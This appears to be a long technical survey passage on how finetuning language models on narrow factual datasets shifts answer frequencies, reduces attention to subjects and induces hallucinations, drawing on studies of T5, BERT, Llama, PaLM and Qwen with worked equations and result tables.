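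On the medium split, the spoiled answers were mostly well-known cities. London was the right answer in 19 per cent of the 58 cases, compared with 6 per cent of all questions. Paris, Berlin, Barcelona, Vienna and Brooklyn together made up another 33 per cent of the cases, compared with 7 per cent of all questions.

The low-mismatch column shows task learning. In 90 of the cases where the model corrected a wrong place, it had originally named the right country and learned to name the city instead. Before finetuning, it also answered 116 questions with something other than a place, usually a year. After finetuning it always named a place, but it was right on only 11 of these questions. On the rest, it had learned the form of the answer but not the fact. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using such cases to detect questions that a model can't answer.

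### Moscow and Baku as a change of prior

Kazemi and colleagues open with the example of Marat Makhmutov, who was born in Moscow. The pretrained model gave his birthplace correctly, but after finetuning on five Moscow answers and five Baku answers, it answered Baku. They point out that ordinary text mentions Baku far less often than Moscow, so the equal split makes Baku much more common than it was in pretraining. Forgetting doesn't obviously explain the error, since both cities appeared equally often in finetuning.

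Bayes' rule gives a way to put this in numbers, although the calculation is only an illustration and not a measurement of T5. The probability of an answer depends on how common it is in general and on how well it fits the person in question. If finetuning changes the first factor and leaves the second alone, then for a subject $s$ and an answer $a$

$$p_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{f_{\text{finetuning}}(a)}{f_{\text{pretraining}}(a)}$$

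where $f$ is the frequency of the answer in each set. Suppose the pretrained model gives Moscow a probability of 0.5 and Baku 0.2. Nobody has counts from the pretraining text at hand, but Moscow is an answer 13 times in LAMA and Baku 4 times, and those numbers can stand in for them. With five examples of each city in finetuning, the new weights are

$$\text{Moscow: } 0.5 \times \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.19, \qquad \text{Baku: } 0.2 \times \tfrac{5}{4} = 0.25$$

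and Baku overtakes Moscow. If these were the only two candidates, Baku's probability would now be about 57 per cent.

Moscow stays ahead of Baku only if the pretrained model's odds for Moscow over Baku are greater than 13 to 4. London occurs 59 times in LAMA, so it would need odds of almost 15 to 1. A common city then remains the top answer only where the pretrained model gave it a very high probability, which would explain why the finetuned T5 was right much more often when it did name one.

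The formula removes any answer that never occurs in finetuning, because that answer has a frequency of zero. This is the most extreme form of range shift. The actual change was milder, since the finetuned model still ranked many of the excluded answers among its top five.

The adjustment would be correct if the test answers were as evenly spread as those in the finetuning set. It does harm because answers in the LAMA test set follow the natural frequencies, which the pretrained model already fit better.

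### The frequencies a model starts with

A pretrained model also relies on answer frequencies before any finetuning. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the evenly spread collection, compared it with LAMA using BERT, an early model that fills in masked words. For each relation, the five most common right answers accounted for an average of 48 per cent of the facts in LAMA, but only 8 per cent in the even collection. BERT's five most common answers accounted for 58 per cent of its answers on LAMA and 52 per cent on the even collection. It gave much the same few answers to both sets, and its accuracy fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on the even one.

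The wording of the prompt strongly affected which answers BERT favoured. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject's name as well as the answer, the distribution of BERT's answers still had a correlation above 0.6 with the one it gave with the name, in more than half of the relations. On a test of where people worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40 per cent and "x used to work in y" scored 11 per cent. The birthplace prompt did better because it produced answers whose frequencies were closer to those in the test.

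Training on facts can make this bias worse, even if the model's weights stay fixed. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) studied prompts that a program had adjusted on about a thousand facts per relation until BERT gave the right answers. One prompt, for the relation "position held", led BERT to answer "bishop" for every test subject. Under several of the methods tested, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, the most common continent in the training facts.

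They also estimated how much of the improvement came from such patterns. They called a test fact easy if a simple statistical model or a network without pretrained knowledge could predict it from the training facts. On the easy facts, BERT's accuracy rose from 41.5 per cent with hand-written prompts to 75.6 per cent with their best prompts. On the rest, it rose from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent. Better recall may explain some of the improvement in both groups, but the improvement was far larger on the easy facts.

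Because the prompts did not change the stored facts, these results are consistent with the idea that frequency shock changes which answer a model is most likely to give, without necessarily erasing any facts. They don't show what happened inside T5, where every weight could change.

### Two ways to reduce the harm

Kazemi and colleagues explain why it is hard to fix this by building a finetuning set with every answer in its natural proportion. Adding facts with rare answers raises coverage but lowers the correlation, unless trainers also add a prohibitively large number of facts with common answers. The researchers therefore kept the data and tried two changes to the method.

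One method is to average the finetuned model's score for each answer with the score from the original model prompted with worked examples. The other is to mix the pretraining task into finetuning, so that entities keep appearing at their usual frequencies. The best result with this method used 15 pretraining examples for every factual question. Results for the large model are below.

| Method | Low mismatch | Medium mismatch | High mismatch |
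|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning alone | 51.9 | 43.6 | 18.0 |
| Averaging with the worked-examples model | 53.5 | 46.9 | 26.2 |
| Mixing in the pretraining task, 15 to 1 | 52.7 | 45.6 | 19.5 |
| Both | 53.4 | 47.2 | 26.7 |

Mixing alone raised the score on the disjoint split by only 1.5 points, back to the 19.5 per cent the model had scored before finetuning, so practising the task brought no net gain. The small model recovered from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent, still below its original 12.6. One possible reason mixing didn't help more is that a model can tell short, repetitive factual questions from ordinary text and learn different answer frequencies for each, but the experiments don't test this.

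Averaging helped far more with the disjoint answers, but even both remedies together scored slightly below the 27.0 per cent that worked examples achieved without finetuning. Across the three splits, the combination averaged 42.5 per cent, compared with 37.8 for plain finetuning and 38.9 for worked examples without finetuning. So if trainers don't know which answers the model will need, plain finetuning on facts may be worse than not finetuning.

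The combination also corrected most of the bias towards rare places. When the combined model named one of the ten, it was right 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent after plain finetuning. Averaging without mixing raised it only to 29.5 per cent.

### Related effects in newer models

Studies of newer models have looked at similar effects, but not with these splits. In the closest study, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between one and 3,000 new facts. They report that when the training data favour certain entities, the model tends to fall back on a few over-represented answers. This looks like range shift in a model five years newer than T5, finetuned with LoRA rather than in full.

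Their experiment was about adding knowledge, however, and they did not hold the facts fixed while varying how often each answer occurred. In nearly all settings, the model lost more of the other facts than it gained. The learning rate was also ten times the one used for T5, though rates for LoRA and full finetuning aren't directly comparable.

Frequency bias also affects tasks that don't ask for an entity. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tests whether models can judge if one statement follows from another. Models were right more often when word frequencies pointed to the right answer. Finetuning on examples of the task strengthened this tendency.

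Finetuning can teach models that answer questions about videos a different shortcut, relying on the wording of the options. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about short clips of people handling objects, after removing every question that the model could answer three times in a row without the video. They then tested the finetuned model with and without the video, both on similar clips and on Perception Test, which has different videos and questions.

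| Test | Video shown, before | Video shown, after | Text only, before | Text only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 49.1 | 89.6 | 19.3 | 49.8 |
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 21.3 | 38.3 |

The finetuned model could answer half of the questions about similar clips without seeing them. This happened with all seven models Shin and colleagues tried, which had up to 32 billion parameters, and as few as 1,000 training questions were enough. Reshuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the model was not simply learning which position tended to be right. Shin and colleagues conclude that some regularity in the text of the options revealed the answer, although they don't identify it.

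On Perception Test, total accuracy stayed the same while text-only accuracy rose by 17 points. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut had replaced some of the model's use of the video. But the filter had removed questions that the original model got right from the text. This pushed the original model's text-only score below chance, so a model that only made different mistakes would score higher. That may explain part of the rise on Perception Test, but it can't explain the score of 49.8 per cent on similar clips, which is far above chance.

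The improvement didn't require the shortcut. Shin and colleagues measured which directions text alone occupies in the model's internal activations, then removed the part of every weight update that acts on those directions. Accuracy on similar clips was almost unchanged at 89.2 per cent, while the text-only gain shrank from 30.5 points to 6. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3 per cent.

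### Less varied answers

Finetuning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives to open-ended requests, even though many answers are acceptable. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) finetuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a varied collection of instructions with sample responses. They then scored the similarity of several answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the answers shared more words and phrases.

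On short writing instructions, overlap rose from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B, from 13.9 to 45.0 for OLMo-2-13B and from 8.4 to 35.9 for Pythia-12B. These three models had only been pretrained, so earlier finetuning can't have affected the result. Another model scored the quality of the answers higher than before. Among the six models, overlap fell only for Qwen-3-8B on short stories, from 24.9 to 22.3.

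Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two causes, forgetting and a neglect of rare patterns in the finetuning data. To test the second, they used focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens that the model doesn't yet predict well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the usual loss. With $\gamma = 2$, the update for a token at $p = 0.9$ is about 3 per cent of its usual size, while at $p = 0.1$ it is about 22 per cent larger than usual. On the writing instructions, this reduced Mistral-12B's overlap from 44.5 to 29.3, and a version that also limits forgetting reduced it to 21.2. Quality fell only slightly.

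The improvement fits the study's explanation, but focal loss also stops the model from becoming very confident about common tokens, which would make its answers more varied even if rare patterns played no special part. The losses ranked much the same on a second test, in which a classifier judges whether answers differ in meaning. Neither test measures rare entities separately, so we can't tell from the study whether those in particular disappeared. The study does show that outputs can narrow after finetuning on a varied dataset, even when no one has restricted the answers.

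The lost variety can matter even when a question has a single right answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko finetuned Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, then gave it several attempts at each problem in a separate test. The model found the right answer at least once for 30.9 per cent of the problems when finetuned with the usual loss, and for 38.6 per cent with their combined loss. The share of correct attempts did not rise (it was 15.1 per cent with the usual loss and 14.7 per cent with the combined loss), so the extra solutions came from the model trying a wider range of approaches.

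## Finetuning on well-known or little-known entities

Two equally narrow finetuning sets, such as the one about heads of state and the one about village mayors, can differ in how well the model learned their facts in pretraining. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that this difference affects how well the finetuned model answers questions about people outside the set. Ghosal and colleagues argue that finetuning on little-known people trains the model to ignore whom a question is about and guess the answer from the type of question. This can happen even if every fact in the set is true and appeared in the pretraining text.

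They first observed the effect in a small transformer they had pretrained on made-up facts. Each fact was a string of three tokens for the subject, relation and answer. A few subjects came up very often and most came up rarely, as in real text. For finetuning, they replaced the relation token with a new token that stood for the same relation in question form. Finetuning on the most frequent subjects led to 10 per cent higher accuracy on held-out facts than finetuning on the least frequent ones. The model had learned the rare facts too, since it could complete all of them in the pretraining format. More pretraining and more even subject frequencies both reduced the gap.

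### Two sources for an answer

To explain the gap, Ghosal and his co-authors would need to track every weight in the simulated network, so they analyse a simpler one with a single attention layer and a single head. Each token $t$ has a fixed vector $\phi(t)$ that is orthogonal to all the others. Given a subject $s$ and a question token $q$, the network gives every possible answer a score:

$$z = w\,W_V\phi(s) + (1-w)\,W_V\phi(q)$$

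The value matrix $W_V$ stores which answers go with which token. The attention weight $w$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the subject counts compared with the question token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $f$.

The salience of a fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer $a$:

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

Ghosal and colleagues prove that a fact's salience is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining, provided that its subject didn't appear too often in other facts. This justifies using popularity as a stand-in for salience in large models, where nobody can compute salience directly.

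Suppose the question token for occupations favours "actor" over "chemist" by 2. A famous chemist has a salience of 6 and an obscure one has 3, and neither has a stored association with acting.

| | Weight on subject 0.50 | Weight on subject 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Question's support for "actor" | 0.50 × 2 = 1.00 | 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 |
| Famous chemist's support for "chemist" | 0.50 × 6 = 3.00 | 0.27 × 6 = 1.62 |
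| Obscure chemist's support for "chemist" | 0.50 × 3 = 1.50 | 0.27 × 3 = 0.81 |

At the lower weight, the network still gets the famous chemist right but answers "actor" for the obscure one. The value matrix is the same in both columns, so the network still stores the right answer. If $d$ is the question token's preference for the wrong answer, the stored fact loses once

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

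which in the example happens at a weight of 0.40 for the obscure chemist and 0.25 for the famous one. Less salient facts are therefore the first to disappear from the output.

### How one fact shifts attention for every subject

The attention weight comes from two scores, $\alpha_s$ for the subject and $\alpha_q$ for the question token:

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha_s}}{e^{\alpha_s} + e^{\alpha_q}}, \qquad \alpha_s = \phi(s)^\top W_{KQ}\,\phi(q), \qquad \alpha_q = \phi(q)^\top W_{KQ}\,\phi(q)$$

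Finetuning minimises $L = -\log f_a$, where $f_a$ is the probability of the right answer. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = s_{\text{rel}} - q_{\text{rel}}, \qquad s_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a) - f)^\top W_V\phi(s), \qquad q_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a) - f)^\top W_V\phi(q)$$

The vector $\phi(a) - f$ is the error, which is positive for the right answer and negative for every other answer that has some probability. The two products are the relevance of the subject and the relevance of the question token, and they measure how much each would help to correct the error. Training shifts weight to whichever token is more relevant. In terms of the attention matrix, the update is

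$$\Delta W_{KQ} \propto (s_{\text{rel}} - q_{\text{rel}})\left[\phi(s)\phi(q)^\top - \phi(q)\phi(q)^\top\right]$$

The first product in the brackets changes $\alpha_s$ for this subject only, because the token vectors are orthogonal. The second changes $\alpha_q$, which competes with the subject's score in every question that uses the same question token. If the question token is the more relevant of the two, $\alpha_q$ rises by some amount $t$, and the weight on any other subject $s'$ becomes

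$$w' = \frac{e^{\alpha_{s'}}}{e^{\alpha_{s'}} + e^{\alpha_q + t}}$$

If both scores start out equal, the weight is $1/(1+1) = 0.50$. If $\alpha_q$ then rises by 1, the subject's relative score falls by 1 and the weight drops to $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. This change made the network forget the obscure chemist, and it affects people who never appeared in finetuning. A single step changes $\alpha_q$ by much less than 1, but steps on many facts of the same relation add up.

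The sign depends on both how well known the subject is and which answer is right. In the next table, "actor" and "chemist" are the only possible answers, $w$ is 0.50, and the question token again favours "actor" by 2. Support is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one.

| Finetuning fact | Subject's support | Question's support | Probability of right answer | $s_{\text{rel}} - q_{\text{rel}}$ | Attention to subjects |
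|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure actor | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | −0.18 | falls |
| Famous actor | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | +0.07 | rises |
| Obscure chemist | 1 | −2 | 0.38 | +1.87 | rises |

In this model, finetuning on a little-known subject is harmful when the common answer happens to be right, because the network can then guess it from the question. Finetuning on an obscure chemist trains the network to attend to the subject, because the question token points to the wrong answer.

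Ghosal and colleagues simulated the one-layer network. As finetuning continued, the weight on the relation token approached 1, the weight on the subject fell towards zero, and accuracy declined steeply.

### The same answers with famous or obscure subjects

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the prediction on pretrained language models. They used three relations from PopQA, a set of questions about entities that vary widely in popularity, and kept only the questions with the most common answer in each relation (USA for country, soccer for sport and actor for occupation). They split these questions in half by the subject's Wikipedia popularity. The more popular half includes a question about which country Chrysler is in (popularity 55,586), and the less popular half includes the same question about a place called Robinson (142).

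Both halves have the same relations and the same three answers. The test questions have none of these answers, so a model that guesses "actor" from the question gets them wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning, no worked examples | 20.1% |
| Finetuned on well-known subjects | 44.5% |
| Finetuned on little-known subjects | 37.4% |

Even finetuning on little-known subjects nearly doubled accuracy, so it was harmful only relative to what the same amount of finetuning could have achieved. In Kazemi and colleagues' disjoint split, by contrast, T5 got slightly worse at answers missing from the finetuning set. Part of the reason is probably that T5 could already handle fill-in-the-gap sentences before finetuning, while the model here first had to learn to reply to a question with a short answer.

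The two finetuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap between them widened as less popular questions were added. This suggests that well-known subjects don't help only because many test subjects are well known too. The one-layer model predicts the widening gap, because a loss of attention stops it from recalling weaker facts but not salient ones.

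The team also measured attention in Llama-2-7B. For each layer, they took the largest attention weight from the end of the prompt to any token of the subject's name, and averaged it over heads and test questions. Beyond the first few layers, the model finetuned on well-known subjects attended to the name considerably more than the model finetuned on little-known ones. This matches the prediction, but it is only a correlation, because they did not test whether restoring the lost attention would bring back the right answers.

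The design also suits the theory well because the question alone determines the answer in both halves. This is the condition under which the formula predicts that obscure subjects are harmful. A finetuning set with more varied answers should produce a smaller gap.

### Half the entities can be enough

The gap appeared in more ordinary finetuning sets. Finetuning on the better-known half beat finetuning on the lesser-known half by 6 per cent on PopQA as a whole and by 4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a similar collection built from Wikidata. The researchers had no popularity figures for history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so they ranked them by the pretrained model's loss. Llama-2-7B scored 61.4 per cent after finetuning on the most familiar questions, 55.6 per cent after finetuning on the least familiar, and 58.8 per cent after finetuning on the whole set. Ranking by loss may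 partly separate easy questions from hard ones, so this result is weaker evidence about entities than the PopQA test.

On PopQA and EntityQuestions, finetuning on only the best-known entities matched or beat finetuning on the full set, which includes many more entities, for both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A narrower choice of entities therefore need not harm the model, and adding entities the model barely knows can reduce its accuracy.

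To control for size, the researchers also finetuned a model on a randomly chosen half of the data. It did much better than the model finetuned on the lesser-known half and only slightly worse than the one finetuned on the better-known half. The lesser-known half therefore gave poor results because of the entities it contained, not its size. The researchers attribute the random half's good result to the well-known facts in it, because training on them pushes attention back towards the subject.

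### Overfitting on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied facts that the model apparently doesn't know at all. In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible but false answer, and here it often means a wrong answer to a question the model could previously answer correctly.

The researchers tested what PaLM 2-S knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, and weakly known if only a random sample was ever right. If no answer was right, they called the fact unknown, as it was for 36 per cent of the questions.

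They then kept the size of the finetuning set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. PaLM learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions was usually best after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the finetuning set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model had learned everything in the set, the unknown facts clearly lowered accuracy.

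A linear equation fits the results well, explaining 86 per cent of the variance:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the set and each $N$ counts the facts the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by $0.5 \times 8.3 = 4.15$ points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the best epoch and the fiftieth, from 43.0 to 38.8. On seven relations absent from finetuning, the penalty was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

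Gekhman and colleagues also finetuned on one kind of fact at a time.

| Finetuning facts | All test facts, best epoch | All test facts, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Finetuning worked best on facts the model could recall some of the time. Facts it already knew well were safe but taught it less, particularly about how to answer questions it was unsure of.

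Overfitting can explain much of this table, but it doesn't fully account for the results of Ghosal and colleagues, who chose the stopping point, learning rate and other settings separately for each finetuning set and still found that the lesser-known half did worse. In the table, too, finetuning only on unknown facts scores 6 points lower than finetuning on maybe-known facts, even at the best epoch. Stopping early prevents most of the later damage, but it can't make up for a lack of useful examples.

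Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At both stopping points, the model then got 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered right, so accuracy no longer declined late in training. But at the best epoch it answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so it got about 36 per cent of all questions right, compared with 43 per cent before the change.

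### A default guess for unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked at what a model answers when it doesn't know. Their hypothesis starts from the observation that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning the facts, by producing the single distribution of answers that fits those examples best:

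$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

They call this an intelligent blind guess, and propose that the finetuned model falls back on it whenever a test question is unfamiliar.

To test this, they finetuned one Llama 2 7B model on each of two versions of MMLU. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the same was true for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

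A similar experiment with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, shows that it matters which finetuning questions are labeled "I don't know". A model finetuned with that label on unfamiliar questions said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of labels were assigned to random questions instead, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that reply.

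The prediction also held for reinforcement learning, where the best response when the model doesn't know the answer depends on the rewards. In one experiment, the reward was 2 for a right letter and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters had an average reward of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$. The model learned to guess when the reward for declining to answer was −3, and to decline when it was 0.

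These experiments explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why it would lose facts it had stored. Ghosal and colleagues explain this loss through attention. If finetuning reduces the attention weight on a question's subject, the model treats even a moderately familiar question like an unfamiliar one and gives its default guess.

### Tests on newer models

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison on five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They sorted facts about places by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly, and finetuned for only one epoch. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B finetuned on 1,920 examples. The score for all test facts gives equal weight to five groups of facts, ranging from those the model never recalled to those it recalled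 most reliably.

| How often the model recalled the finetuning facts | All test facts | Test facts recalled up to 25% of the time | Test facts recalled over 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5 | 16.1 | 83.5 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 40.1 | 84.2 |
| 25 to 50% | 57.5 | 36.6 | 90.7 |
| 50 to 75% | 55.2 | 27.2 | 91.7 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 24.3 | 93.2 |

The model saw each example only once, so the harm does not require repetition. Finetuning on facts that the model never recalled also gave the worst result at 70 billion parameters, 40.8 per cent against 54.9 per cent for the middle group. Performance peaked at 240 examples, and more data often lowered it. With never-recalled facts, Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240.

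The table's results also differ from those of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that well-known finetuning facts helped most with less popular test questions. In the table, weakly recalled test facts benefited most from weakly recalled finetuning facts. Both results may be right, because recall and popularity are different measures, and a fact about a famous place can still be hard to recall. Either way, it would be a mistake to finetune only on the facts a model knows best.

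Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct support for the mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 of them. When all the finetuning questions about one attribute concerned the unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, and attention to the person's name also fell. A small number of unknown facts did far more damage when the finetuning set had no known facts about the same attribute, which fits the idea that well-known examples restore attention to the name.

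They also showed that the order of training matters. A model trained first on unknown facts, then on known ones making up 20 per cent of the data, performed almost as well as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. The improvement extended to attributes that the final known examples did not cover, so finetuning must have suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it. Ghosal and colleagues had suggested the opposite order, with obscure facts after well-known ones.

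The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6 per cent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This would be expected if the effect travels through the shared question tokens, as in the one-layer model.

To control attention, the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its earlier state. The penalty reduced errors, including those on real questions from Wikidata, but on those questions attention to the subject fell further with the penalty than without it. Changes in the attention layers evidently contribute to the harm, though reduced attention to the subject's name may not be the change that causes it.

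Other experiments suggest that the harm occurs outside attention. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes transformers that learned about invented people, then lost much of this knowledge within a few hundred steps of finetuning on new people. Their attention patterns barely changed. A small network with no attention layers reproduced the main results, which suggests that the loss occurs in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of a transformer's facts. Finetuning on a subset of the people from pretraining caused no such loss, which is further evidence that a smaller range of entities is not harmful in itself.

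Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested where in the model the effect occurs by training only some of the layers. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before finetuning.

| Layers trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
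|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers did little damage to the model, and the model learned almost none of the unknown facts. If unknown facts did their damage by shifting attention, training those layers alone should have caused it.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. To test this, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some of the places had names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases, so neither a shortage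 of storage nor a general habit of answering without knowledge explains the difference.

They then varied the similarity in four steps, using 10,000 places each time. They measured similarity before finetuning, as the cosine between the model's representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
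| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation uses the same kind of memory as the one-layer transformer, a matrix that links each subject to its answer. Learning that a new subject $x$ has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

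$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_x,\, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ the output direction of an answer, $\bar u$ the average direction that the model predicted, and $k$ the internal representation of a subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two subjects have similar representations. Ghosal and colleagues assume orthogonal subjects, which sets the last factor to zero. Their model rules out this kind of interference from the start, so the question token is the only route by which one subject can affect another.

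The attention account could still hold for less familiar facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known very well, which are the least sensitive to a loss of attention according to Ghosal's theory. Their unknown facts also differ from those in the PopQA test, which were little known but previously seen. A better experiment would be to train only the attention layers on little-known subjects and then test the model on moderately popular facts.

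Interference also suggests a remedy that lets the model learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues penalised changes in the model's output relative to a copy that had trained on known facts for one epoch. The penalty cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well.

Well-known entities are safe to finetune on only if the data agree with what the model already stores about them. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines training that replaces an existing fact with a new one. In all three models tested, replacing a popular fact disturbed attention to closely connected entities more than replacing a rare one. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average disturbance was 0.956 for popular facts and 0.851 for rare ones. This may be because the model uses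 the same internal pathways for a popular fact as for many others.

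## Whether finetuning on some entities carries over to the others

The trainers in the running example hope that questions about 50 people will teach the model to answer the same question about everyone it has read about. This is hard to test on a model trained on web text, because that text may have included the test questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies.

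Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers pretrained a model on everyone's biography and finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same questions about the other half.

In the simplest version, the pretraining text contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. The pretrained model could recite the biographies almost perfectly. After full finetuning, it answered nearly every question about the people in the finetuning set, but hardly any about the rest. It had in effect memorised the answers for the people in the finetuning set. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times failed in the same way.

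LoRA did slightly better, with 9.7 per cent of the answers right. The model got 33 per cent of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 points of the average over six questions. Always naming New York as the place of work would account for another 2.3. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that forgetting explains the failure, because LoRA changes the model much less than full finetuning does and still barely helped.

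### Rewording and shuffling the biographies

They then varied the pretraining text and kept the same kind of finetuning, using LoRA throughout.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Right answers about people outside the finetuning set |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
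| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The finetuning questions covered only half of the people in every row. Whether finetuning carried over to the other half depended on how the pretraining text had presented the facts.

One reason is that next-token prediction doesn't require the model to connect each fact with the name. If the employer $a_5$ is the fifth fact in every biography, pretraining only ever trains the model on

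$$p(a_5 \mid s, a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$$

where $s$ is the name and $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the facts before it. The question about the employer calls for $p(a_5 \mid s)$. The model can get through pretraining without using the name here at all, because the earlier facts already identify the person. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes 13.4 million combinations, so more than 99 per cent of the people share theirs with nobody else.

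The birth date is the only fact the model has to predict from the name alone, and it was also the one the model could retrieve most often. Shuffling puts each fact directly after the name in about a sixth of the biographies. A single shuffled biography doesn't help, because five of that person's six facts still come after others. The argument doesn't explain why different wording raised accuracy to 41 per cent even with the order fixed.

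### Where the model stores an attribute

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by feeding biographies to the pretrained models and probing for each attribute at several points in the text. The probes were linear, apart from a small adjustment to the input embeddings.

When the training data had one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model could produce the employer only after processing most of the biography. When the data had five biographies per person, reworded and with the facts shuffled, the probe was nearly always right before any of the six facts appeared.

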